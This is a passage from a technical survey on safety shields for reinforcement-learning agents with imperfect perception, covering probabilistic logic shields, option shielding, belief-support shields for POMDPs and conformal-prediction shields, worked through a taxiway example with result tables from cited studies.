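Yang and colleagues attribute part of the rejection shield's weakness to the rounding of noisy readings. There is little support for this in the table, because on average the rejection shield did no worse with noisy sensors than with exact ones. The safety loss seems more important, at least in *Car Racing*, where the sensors detect grass but not the car's speed. With exact sensors on the smoother track, training with the loss alone gave a violation score of 0.14, while reweighting without the loss gave 0.58.

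Noise had its clearest effect in the simpler version of *Stars*. Reweighting without the loss gave a violation score of 0.00 with exact sensors and 0.29 (roughly 4,400 violations) with noisy ones. Adding the loss at α = 1 reduced the score to 0.01. Weighting the loss too heavily was also harmful. At α = 5, the violation score rose to 0.50 and the return fell from 0.74 to 0.17.

### Accurate sensors with wrong probabilities

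The sensor networks were more than 99% accurate on 100 test images, but accuracy only measures whether the more likely answer is correct. The shield's formula uses the probabilities themselves, so they need to be *calibrated*, meaning that among all cases where the network gives a probability of 0.2, the fact is true in 20%. Yang and colleagues don't test calibration.

The table shows how the output changes the shield's effect on the taxiway, for an agent with no preference and for one that chooses left 90% of the time.

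| Network's probability for (1, 0) | Left, no preference | Left, strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.286 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.818 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the true frequency is 0.2 but the network is overconfident and gives 0.001, the shield has almost no effect. An accuracy test can't detect the problem, because (2, 0) is the more likely answer with either number. Calibration isn't sufficient either. As the last column shows, an agent that strongly prefers left still turns left 88% of the time even with the correct value of 0.2.

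Sensors can also lose calibration when the agent's behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues trained the *Stars* and *Pacman* sensors on random images with 30 fires, and an agent that learns to follow stars or avoid fires will see different scenes. ProbLog also treats separate sensor facts as independent unless the program links them. If a dirty lens can hide two fires at once, the program underestimates the chance that both readings are wrong.

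### Logic shields for several agents

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) gives each agent in a group its own logic shield and extends the method to Q-learning. It uses "safe" to mean any behaviour the designer wants. In the game Stag Hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone is penalised, while hunting a hare gives a small, certain reward. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned about 2 per round. With a shield that treated hunting hares as completely unsafe, both hunted stags and earned 5.

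In a grid-world version, the results depended heavily on the wording of the rules. Unshielded agents had 0.1 successful hunts per episode. A shield that required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag raised this to about 13, and a stricter shield raised it to 77. When agents shared network parameters, shielding some of them also made the others more cooperative.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the shielded group is at least as safe as the unshielded one by each shield's own measure. They point out that the result concerns expected safety and doesn't guarantee that any single step is safe. The exception is a shield that gives every action but one a safety probability of zero, which leaves the agent no choice.

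### Looking further ahead with options

The taxiway program above works because its rule already marks left at (1, 0) as fatal, which someone can only determine by calculating future steps. A designer without a model of the environment might require only that the next position be on the pavement. Left at (1, 0) meets this requirement because the aircraft stays at position 1 for one more step. The aircraft is then at (1, −1), where every command has a safety probability of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

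The program can include future steps, but the cost grows quickly. Yang and colleagues measured this in *Pacman*:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | no result |

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead by applying the shield to whole manoeuvres. An *option* is a fixed way of behaving that runs for several steps, such as "drive to the next crossing on the left". The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps, which satisfies

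P(safe|s, o) = E[P(safe|s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe|s′, o))].

Here a is the option's next action, s′ is the state that follows, and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, only the current step counts. Otherwise, the formula multiplies the safety of the current step by the safety of the rest of the option. If every option ends within N steps, applying the formula repeatedly gives the unique correct values after at most N rounds.

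Calculating the expectation exactly would require transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead train a *safety critic*, a table or neural network that updates its estimate after each observed step. The logic program still evaluates one step at a time, and the critic learns how these evaluations combine over the whole option. The shield then reweights the options with the same formula Yang and colleagues use for actions.

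On the taxiway, an option called "shift one position left" could command left and then right. At (1, 0) with reliable steering, the first step has safety 1 and the second has safety 0, so the product is 0 and the shield never starts the manoeuvre. But the critic does not account for anything after the option ends. In the failing version, an aircraft that starts this option at (2, 0) ends it at (1, −1) with probability 0.09. The option counts as completely safe because the aircraft is still on the pavement at (1, −1), even though an accident is certain from there.

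The researchers tested the method on two maps of a simulated city, with 10 training runs of 500,000 steps each. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous action 30% of the time instead of taking the one it chose, so it had to turn away from pedestrians early. Option shielding reduced violations by 75% compared with a one-step logic shield when the critic was trained alongside the agent, and by 98% when the critic was trained beforehand. On the larger map, agents that chose single actions never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding with a critic trained alongside the agent reduced violations there by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options.

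The critic learns from steps that an agent has taken, so training it beforehand requires experience in which some options broke the rules. Designers must also supply the options. These experiments used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the results show the benefit of a longer lookahead but not how well it works when a camera misreads the state.

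## Can a shield protect every state the agent might be in?

When a network is unsure of the state, a logic shield makes risky commands less likely but doesn't rule them out. A stricter shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in and blocks any command that could lead to an accident from any of them. This guarantees safety without access to the true state, but engineers must supply a correct list of the observations that each state can produce.

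### Keeping track of the possible states

Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose states the agent cannot see. In state s, the agent instead receives an observation z with probability O(z|s). The agent could use its past commands and observations to calculate a *belief*, which gives the probability that it is in each state. The *belief support* is the set of states with probability above zero.

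A shield can update the support B after a command a and an observation z without calculating the belief:

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z|s′) > 0}.

The shield collects every state the command could lead to from any state in B, then deletes those that could not have produced the observation. The update depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, not on how likely they are.

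Suppose the taxiway aircraft has reliable steering and a camera system that always reads the heading correctly but can misreport the position by one. The support is {(1, 0), (2, 0)} and the aircraft holds its course. If the system reports position 2, both states remain in the support, because either could have produced that reading. If it reports position 3, only (2, 0) remains.

The support also keeps information from earlier steps. If the support was {(1, 0)} and the aircraft held its course, the support stays {(1, 0)} even if the camera system reports position 2.

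### Why the probabilities don't matter

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) describes how to compute shields for *almost-sure reach-avoid specifications*. These require the agent to reach a goal state with probability 1 and an unsafe state with probability 0.

For these two extreme probabilities, only the support matters. Let b(s) be the belief's probability for state s, and let p(s) be the probability of an accident from s under some fixed policy that uses only past commands and observations. The overall probability of an accident is

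Σ b(s) · p(s).

This sum is zero exactly when p(s) is zero for every state in the support, whatever the weights. The same reasoning applies to reaching the goal, because a weighted average of probabilities is 1 only if all of them are 1. A belief is winning if some policy meets the specification, and losing otherwise, so whether it is winning depends only on its support. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy works from each state in the subset.

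In an earlier example, the aircraft was at (2, 0) with probability 98% and at (1, 0) with probability 2%. A shield that requires 95% safety allows the aircraft to move left. A support-based shield blocks that move, and would block it even if the probability of (1, 0) were one in a million. But its guarantee doesn't require errors to be independent. If glare makes the camera system misread (1, 0) as (2, 0) throughout a run, (1, 0) stays in the support and the shield keeps blocking the move.

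### Two supports on the taxiway

With the support {(1, 0), (2, 0)} and reliable steering, the shield allows hold and right:

| Command | Next state from (1, 0) | Next state from (2, 0) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, −1), accident certain | (2, −1) | Block |
| Hold | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | Allow |
| Right | (1, +1) | (2, +1) | Allow |

After a hold command, the aircraft can keep holding forever. After a right command, a left command brings it to (2, 0) or (3, 0), where it has room to turn left. An aircraft that was really at (2, 0) has therefore lost two steps but isn't trapped at the edge.

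The support {(2, −1), (4, +1)} is worse. It can arise if the only sensor measures distance to the centre line, but not the side or the heading. The shield allows no command there, because the only safe command is right at (2, −1) and left at (4, +1). Since this support is losing, the shield must keep the agent from reaching it.

Checking each possible state separately is not enough to protect them all. With the same sensor, suppose the support is {(3, −1), (3, +1)}. Every command is safe in both states as long as the shield knows which state the aircraft is in. But hold leads to {(2, −1), (4, +1)}, so a shield that plans with supports blocks it. It allows left, which leads to {(2, −1), (4, 0)}. The command right then takes the aircraft to (1, 0) or (4, +1). These are at different distances from the centre line, so the shield can tell them apart from the next reading, and each has a safe command.

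### Computing the winning supports

In principle, engineers can treat each support as a state of a new MDP, which the agent can observe fully, and solve that MDP by working backwards, but the number of supports can make this impractical. The distance sensor gives one reading for 3 of the 15 taxiway states, a second for another 6 and a third for the remaining 6, which makes 7 + 63 + 63 = 133 non-empty supports. If every state could produce every reading, there would be 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. Junges and colleagues tried this direct method with decision diagrams, and it ran out of time (15 minutes) or memory on 9 of 12 test problems.

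Their faster method starts with simple policies, which always react to the same observation in the same way. It describes such a policy in a logical formula with three conditions:

1. The policy never reaches an unsafe state from the states it covers.
2. It also covers every state it can reach.
3. From every covered state, some path leads to the goal.

If a solver finds a policy that meets these conditions, all covered states with the same observation form a winning support. But simple policies often fail because the right action can depend on what happened earlier. In one maze, the agent has to go north in two cells and south in a third that looks identical. The algorithm therefore adds each policy it finds as a *shortcut*, a new action that commits the agent to following that policy from then on, and searches again. In the maze, the first search covers two other cells, and the second covers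 the two cells where the agent must go north. The algorithm stops when the solver finds nothing new.

The search can miss some winning supports, but every support it finds is winning, so engineers can stop it early and still have a correct shield. They only have to store the largest supports, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. At runtime, the shield updates the support after each step and allows an action only if every support it could lead to is in the winning region. Each support in the region has at least one such action.

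The shield doesn't force the agent to make progress. If the goal is (3, 0), an aircraft that holds its course at (2, 0) forever is safe but never arrives. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every allowed action in each support it keeps returning to, as a randomly exploring agent does. Their proof doesn't limit how many steps this takes.

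They tested the method on six kinds of grid problem. The table shows one version of each.

| Problem | Task and hidden information | States | Possible supports | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps; position unknown | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without running out of fuel; noisy position and battery readings | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s |
| Rocks | Collect valuable rocks, not dangerous ones; quality unknown until sampled | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s |
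| Intercept | Catch a robot before it escapes; limited view | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 s |
| Evade | Escape a faster robot; limited view | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 s |
| Avoid | Get past patrolling robots; their speed is uncertain | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 s |

The number of supports depends heavily on how many states share an observation. A larger version of Obstacle has 65 states and 4 observations, while a larger version of Avoid has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations, yet both have about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports.

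### Learning with a support-based shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* uses these shields to train agents on the same six problems. It compares five deep learning algorithms: deep Q-networks, double deep Q-networks, PPO, soft actor-critic with a memory layer, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The next table gives results for REINFORCE over 5,000 training episodes, averaged across the six problems. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

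| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the shield's model matches the simulator on what can happen. The experiments are more informative about learning. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reaches the goal after about 47 steps on average, so it collects the reward from the start. In Avoid, unshielded agents learned to wait in a corner and earned an average reward of −100, when 991 was possible.

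The shield helped much less in Evade, where it mostly blocks actions that rarely cause a collision. A random agent reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with the shield, compared with about 1% without it. A shield can also lower the reward when episodes are short. In Refuel, it sends the rover back to recharge whenever the fuel might not last. Unshielded agents did better in very short episodes because they risked running out of fuel and often succeeded.

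The agent can also receive the support as an input, with or without a shield. This helped REINFORCE learn faster in Avoid and Obstacle, because the agent no longer had to work out its possible positions from past observations. But it did not make an unshielded agent safe. In one situation in Obstacle, a deep Q-network that received the support estimated a return of 784 for going south and 733 for going west, although going south could cause a collision from some of the possible positions. The network estimates an average return, so a likely gain can outweigh a possible crash. In a test in the study's appendix, an unshielded agent that received the observation, the support and the shield's list of allowed actions still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

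The results for removing the shield seem to contradict the *Snake* experiments, where most agents trained with a shield were less safe without it than agents that never had one. Here, agents that lost the shield suddenly still had about half as many violations after training as agents trained without one. One likely reason is that these agents kept learning after they lost the shield, whereas the *Snake* agents were tested without time to adapt. Agents that lost the shield suddenly had 1,867 violations during training as they adapted. Fading the shield out avoided most of these violations, but an agent that must never have an accident still has to keep its shield.

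### Splitting the problem into parts

A larger grid or one more moving robot can create too many supports even for the faster method. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, reduce the number by dividing the problem. If a robot has to cross four rooms, they first compute the winning supports for the room that contains the goal. They then use the safe entrances to that room as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and continue outwards in the same way. They call the result a *factored* shield.

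Their agent uses a planning algorithm called POMCP, which simulates thousands of possible futures before each decision, instead of learning a policy in advance. The shield can remove forbidden actions from the current decision only, or it can also check every action within the simulations. The table shows the three test problems where a shield for the whole problem was not ready after an hour. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

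| Problem | States | Return without shield (unsafe visits) | Factored shield, current decision only | Factored shield, simulations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Checking the simulations raised the return because the planner no longer based its estimates on futures that the shield would later block. In the largest problem, however, the shielded agent's return was still only about half the unshielded agent's.

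Splitting can also make the shield too strict. Sheng and colleagues describe a robot that can reach the goal safely only by first going back into the previous room. The analysis of the whole grid finds this route, but the room-by-room analysis misses it and treats the robot's position as losing.

A more serious weakness is that POMCP represents the belief by a random sample of states, and the shield checks only the states in the sample. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 misses it about 37% of the time, leaving it unprotected. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend a large enough sample. Updating the belief's support exactly would avoid the risk.

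*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) has the parts work in parallel. Each part has its own shield, which tracks the possible states in that part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. In tests where computing a single shield was still feasible, this usually saved time, with a drop from 598 to 55 seconds for an Obstacle problem with 101 states.

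Carr and colleagues claim an improvement of two orders of magnitude in problem size, but the sizes they list show a smaller one. The largest problem solved with a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest listed for the compositional method has 49,235, about five times as many. The compositional method also solved one problem with too many states for them to count. In every case, they chose by hand how to divide the problem.

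Their proof shows that no allowed action leads to an unsafe state, but not that the shields always have an allowed action in common. Suppose engineers split the taxiway between positions 3 and 4, and the aircraft has the distance sensor and the support {(3, −1), (3, +1)}. The left-hand shield can allow hold, because (2, −1) has a safe command and (4, +1) lies outside its part. At the next step the left-hand shield allows only right and the right-hand shield allows only left, so the agent has no action that both allow. A robot that can stop may stay safe, but an aircraft that keeps rolling leaves the pavement in one of the two cases.

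### A correct list of possible observations

These shields tolerate large errors in the transition probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a shield for a pure safety rule stays correct as long as its model includes every move that can happen, even if it also includes moves that cannot. For a reach-avoid specification, the model must include exactly the moves that can happen, because otherwise its only route to the goal might depend on a move that cannot. Both results assume that the model's observation function is correct.

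The guarantee requires the support to always contain the true state. Suppose engineers assume that the camera system is off by at most one position, and the aircraft is at (1, 0) with the support {(1, 0), (2, 0)}. The aircraft holds its course, and a reflection makes the system report position 3. The update deletes the true state, (1, 0), and the shield now allows left. The aircraft leaves the pavement two steps later, although every calculation was correct for the list of possible readings the engineers supplied. A single reading missing from that list can cause this, even if the reading is rare.

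Adding possible readings to the list is safe, but it makes the supports larger. The growth is manageable for a sensor with a known physical limit, such as a camera that cannot see around a corner. A neural classifier has no such limit, because an unusual image might make it confuse almost any two states. If engineers list every reading as possible in every state, the update never removes a state from the support, and the camera no longer helps the shield.

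TaxiNet comes close to this case. Eight of the nine combinations of true and estimated heading in its confusion matrix occurred in testing, and testing cannot rule out the ninth. If engineers count all nine as possible, an aircraft that starts at position 5 with an unknown heading has no allowed command, even if the system always reads its position correctly, because no reading can remove (5, +1) from the support. Designers can avoid such large supports by accepting a small chance that the set omits the true state, as in conformal methods, or by using error rates estimated from labelled data, as Scarbro and Mangal do.

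## Can a shield act on a set of states that probably contains the true one?

A support-based shield must cover every state that could have produced the camera's reading, however unlikely. Conformal prediction usually gives a smaller set, but with a limited chance that the set omits the true state. It needs only labelled examples that resemble the images the aircraft will capture later, not a model of the camera or the network.

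### From scores to a prediction set

Engineers first collect N *calibration pairs*, each consisting of an image and the aircraft's true state at that moment. The network must not have trained on these images. For each pair, the engineers compute a *score* that is high when the network did badly. A common score for a classifier is

1 − (the probability that the network gives to the true state).

They sort the scores and choose the k-th smallest as a cut-off, where

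k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the share of misses they accept. Statisticians call such a cut-off a *quantile*. For a new image, the *prediction set* contains every state whose score would be at or below the cut-off. With 99 pairs and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose the calibration pairs and the new pair are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of the 100 pairs are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. The score of the new image's true state, which nobody can compute, is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. In general,

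P(the set contains the true state) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong. A logic shield uses them directly, whereas here a poor network raises the cut-off, which makes the sets larger.

But the guarantee is an average over all images. If the 15 taxiway states are equally common and α is 0.05, the sets could omit the true state in three quarters of the images from state (1, 0) and still meet the guarantee, as long as they never omitted it elsewhere.

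It is also an average over the calibration data that the engineers might have collected, so one particular collection can do worse. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a stricter version that replaces α with

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

The coverage then holds for the actual calibration data with probability at least 1 − δ. With 825 pairs and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.043, so engineers who want 95% coverage must compute the cut-off for about 99.3%. For 99% coverage, this formula requires about 15,000 pairs.

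### Allowing what is acceptable in every state of the set

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues starts from a perfect-perception shield with an absolute threshold. Let Δ(s) be the set of actions whose risk in state s is at most λ. For a prediction set C, the conformal shield allows

⋂ Δ(s), taken over all states s in C.

The shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield allows it in every state of the set. Computing Δ requires a model of how the aircraft moves, but not of how its position on the taxiway produces an image.

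Consider the failing version of the taxiway, with λ = 0.05 and a horizon of five. The camera takes a picture, and the network gives these probabilities:

| State | Probability | Commands allowed in this state |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 0.62 | right |
| (2, 0) | 0.30 | hold, right |
| (3, +1) | 0.05 | left |
| All others together | 0.03 | – |

With the cut-off of 0.85 from above, the 90% prediction set is {(3, −1), (2, 0)}, and the shield allows right. Suppose the engineers want 99% confidence instead, and the highest of their 99 calibration scores is 0.96. Every state with a probability of at least 0.04 then enters the set, which adds (3, +1), where only left is allowed. No command is acceptable in all three states, so the shield allows none, even though each state has a command with a risk of at most 0.01.

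Loosening the threshold slightly, to λ = 0.1, makes every command acceptable in all three states, because a wrong turn near the middle still leaves time for a correction that works 90% of the time.

The conformal shield builds each set from a single image, so it cannot rule out a state that earlier images and commands exclude. It also checks each state separately, so with reliable steering it would allow hold for the set {(3, −1), (3, +1)}. A support-based shield blocks hold for that set when the sensor can't distinguish the two sides.

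An accurate network can also produce an empty set. Its cut-off might be as low as 0.3, so only states with a probability of at least 0.7 enter the set. If an ambiguous image gives two states 0.5 each, the set is empty, and the formula then allows every action because there are no states to check it against. Engineers should treat an empty set as a stuck state.

### Fewer failures, more stuck agents

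Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on their simulated taxiing robot. They placed the robot at random on the taxiway and recorded 5,500 images with its true position and angle. They used 60% of the images to train a network that assigns each image to one of 15 states. Another 10% were for validation, and calibration and testing got 15% (825 images) each. They tried confidence levels 1 − α of 95%, 99% and 99.5% and risk thresholds λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with a horizon of five steps.

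The safety figures come from model checking instead of test drives. The team counted how often each true state led to each prediction set in the test images, and combined these frequencies with the model of the robot's movements. For runs of 1 to 30 steps, the PRISM model checker then calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck, and finishing. It did this for agents that always choose the worst allowed action, a random one, or the safest one, meaning the one whose highest risk across the states in the prediction set is lowest.

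These calculations are exact for the model, but the model relies on only about 55 test images per state. A prediction set that appears for 1% of a state's images would probably not appear among those 55. The model also draws a new set independently at every step, so it leaves out errors that persist across steps, such as those from glare.

Raising the confidence level reduced the probability of failure but increased the probability of getting stuck, because fewer actions are allowed in every state of a larger set. A stricter risk threshold had a similar effect, though at 95% confidence it reduced failures with only a small increase in stuck runs. The baseline shield, which used only the network's single best estimate, never got stuck. The conformal shield generally failed less often than the baseline. It completed more runs than the baseline at 95% confidence but fewer at higher confidence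 levels. Scarbro and Mangal found the same pattern in a later comparison, where the most cautious conformal shield got stuck in more than 80% of runs.

Part of the reduction in failures comes from runs ending early, because a stuck agent stops and can't fail later. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of failing at each step has a 45% chance of failing within 30 steps. If it also has a 20% chance of getting stuck at each step, its chance of failing falls to 9%, although each step is as dangerous as before. Whether this counts as safer depends on the fallback used when the agent gets stuck.

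Model checking was fast enough at this size, taking between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for a 30-step run. But each extra state doubles the number of possible sets, so Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing the allowed actions only for sets that occur in operation.

### The local guarantee that remains unproved

The abstract of the 2025 paper presents local safety as a result of the construction, but the main text leaves the proof to future work. The desired statement is

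P(risk(s, a) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where s is the true state and a is any action that the shield allows. The probability refers to the states and images that the shielded agent encounters under the worst policy the shield permits.

If the prediction set contains the true state s, every allowed action has a risk of at most λ. The coverage guarantee would therefore imply the statement if the calibration pairs came from the same distribution as the agent's later experience. However, the first pairs come from an unshielded agent, and the shield then causes a control-based shift that breaks exchangeability.

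For example, suppose the sets contain the true state for 60% of images from the edge of the pavement and 99% of images from elsewhere. If 5% of the calibration images come from the edge, overall coverage is about 97%. If the agent then spends half its time at the edge, coverage falls to about 80%, even with the same camera, network and cut-off.

Even if the local guarantee were proved, it would establish little about the safety of a whole run. The formula for risk assumes perfect perception after the current step and the safest possible behaviour. If the miss rate is at most 0.5% per step, the chance of at least one miss over 30 steps is at most 15%, but at a rate of 5% the same calculation gives no useful limit. Scarbro and colleagues leave a global guarantee under imperfect perception to future work. Even with perfect perception, their bound, 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, reaches 96% after 30 steps at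 the strictest threshold in the study.

### Recalibrating as the agent changes

Scarbro and colleagues propose a loop to bring the calibration data closer to the agent's real experience:

1. Calibrate the perception system on the initial data and build the conformal shield.
2. Run the shielded agent in simulation and collect new pairs of images and true states.
3. Recalibrate on the new pairs, build a new shield, and repeat.

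They have not tested the loop or shown that it converges. It might not, because each round of data is collected under the previous shield. Suppose large prediction sets keep the agent away from the edge, where the network is least accurate. The next round then contains few images from the edge, so the cut-off falls and the sets shrink. The new shield allows more turns, the agent returns to the edge, and coverage is again too low.

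Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve a related problem by adding a margin each time the policy changes. Their example is a car that plans its route around a pedestrian. Observations of people crossing in front of a slow car don't reliably predict what they will do when the car accelerates, so changing the car's plan changes the data. The score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during a trip, and the car must expect the pedestrian to be anywhere within the cut-off q of the predicted position.

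After each batch of trips, the method recalibrates q and calculates how far the next plan could shift the pedestrian's path. If q is 1.2 metres and the shift is at most 0.3 metres, a radius of 1.5 metres is valid for the new plan before the car has tried it. Each round has its own guarantee, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give conditions under which the process converges. The method requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car, and a first radius that is already safe. It doesn't transfer directly to a classifier, because a classifier's output can change abruptly when the camera moves a few centimetres.

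Another option is to calibrate a separate cut-off for each true state. The coverage then holds within every state, however often the agent visits it, provided that the images from that state remain similar. But this takes more data. If the 825 calibration images are divided evenly, each state has 55, enough for a confidence level of at most 55/56, or 98.2%. A level of 99.5% needs at least 199 images per state.

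### Margins for continuous control

When the state is continuous, engineers can measure a perception error as a distance and build it into a control barrier function as a margin. For the train, this function is the distance left over after braking, and it may shrink by at most 10% of its value per second. If the speed reading is exact but the position reading can be wrong by up to q metres, the controller subtracts q from the measured spare distance so that this limit holds for every possible position. With a measured 200 metres to spare, the train could keep its speed of 20 m/s if the position reading were exact, but with q = 5 it must brake gently, at 0.025 m/s².

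The measurement-robust control barrier function in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes a margin of this kind. Finding a valid q for a neural network is difficult. Scarbro and colleagues note that work on vision-based driving with barrier functions often does not bound the vision system's errors. They also describe an approach that learns the limits of a safe set by sampling the state space densely. This approach requires both the images and the network's output to vary smoothly with the state.

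Conformal prediction can also supply q. The score is the distance between the measured and true positions, and q is the cut-off. According to Scarbro and colleagues, *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty Using Conformal Prediction* (2023) combines barrier functions with conformal bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound vary with the state, so a system can use a smaller margin where its readings are more accurate. Scarbro and colleagues consider the 2023 method's guarantees weaker because it works in continuous time. This criticism is surprising because they have not proved a guarantee for their own shielded agent under imperfect perception.

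The train is also an easy case for a margin because braking is the cautious choice wherever the train is, so a larger error only makes it brake earlier. The taxiway has an edge on each side, so when the error is large enough, the possible positions can require opposite commands, whether or not the states are continuous.

### Adaptive sets for the motion of other agents

Prediction sets can also cover the future positions of other agents. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield for a robot that crosses a crowd. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions up to three steps ahead. The score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, which the robot can measure once the predicted time arrives.

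Pedestrians' behaviour can change over time, so the method doesn't assume exchangeability. It computes its cut-off from the last K errors and adjusts the accepted miss rate a after each step:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + η(δ − mₜ).

Here δ is the target miss rate, η is a small step size, and mₜ is 1 if the latest known error exceeded its cut-off and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a, which tends to raise the cut-off. In one example, δ is 0.05, η is 0.0008, K is 30 and a is 0.0495. The latest known error did not exceed its cut-off, so a rises to 0.04954, and the new cut-off is the largest of the last 30 errors, or 0.736 grid cells. With these settings, it would take more than 20 misses to change which error the rule selects, so the cut-off adapts almost entirely because new errors replace old ones.

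The robot must stay at least its usual safety distance plus the cut-off away from each predicted position. It knows its own position only to within a block of four cells, so the shield tracks a belief support, as in the earlier POMDP shields. At every step, the shield works backwards from the end of the three-step prediction to find the supports from which the robot can keep clear of all the regions.

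The guarantee covers only the long-run average. The average probability of keeping the safety distance over T steps is at least

1 − δ − (a₀ + η)/(ηT),

where a₀ is the starting value of a. If a₀ is 0.05, the last term is 63.5/T. The guaranteed average is therefore about 89% after 1,000 steps, and for runs of up to 66 steps the formula guarantees nothing. An average also allows the misses to come together, for instance when a crowd suddenly changes direction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticise adaptive methods for offering only time-averaged guarantees of this kind.

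Sheng and colleagues tested the robot among simulated pedestrians that followed recorded paths. The table shows the share of time the robot kept its distance, averaged over 100 runs, for the largest crowd from each set of recordings.

| Recordings, number of pedestrians | No shield | Shield that trusts the predictions | Adaptive conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
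| Hotel, 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC, 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

The adaptive shield met the 95% target in all nine settings tested, and the shield that treated the predictions as correct met it in four. Planning a step took 0.35 seconds with the adaptive shield and 0.28 without any shield. In the largest crowd, the average trip took 74 seconds instead of 40.

Sheng and colleagues assume that the robot observes every pedestrian's current position exactly, which makes its sensing task easier than the taxiing camera's. The method uses these positions to predict where the pedestrians will go next and to measure the errors in its past predictions. If a camera missed a pedestrian, the method would have no predicted position for the robot to avoid and no error with which to widen the regions around the other pedestrians.

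## Can a shield account for perception error rates estimated from data?

The conformal shield ignores earlier images and treats all the states in its prediction set alike. A belief would give each state a probability that takes the earlier images into account, but calculating one requires the camera system's error rates, which engineers can only estimate from a limited number of labelled images. Scarbro and Mangal's shield therefore tracks every belief consistent with the estimates and allows an action only if it is safe enough under the worst of these beliefs.

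### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

An *interval POMDP* is a POMDP with ranges instead of exact values for some of its probabilities. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) defines a version with ranges for both move and observation probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal's version uses exact probabilities for moves and ranges only for observations. Let Z(o|s) be the probability that the perception system reports o when the true state is s. The model gives a lower limit Z⁻(o|s) and an upper limit Z⁺(o|s), and allows every Z that stays within these limits and whose probabilities add up to 1 for each true state.

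Earlier researchers used such models to compute a complete policy that works for all the probabilities the models allow. In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020) start from an NP-hard optimisation problem, one that no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. They convert it into a more manageable form and solve models with hundreds of thousands of states. A shield only has to check the actions of an agent that already has a policy, but it must do this at every step while the agent is running.

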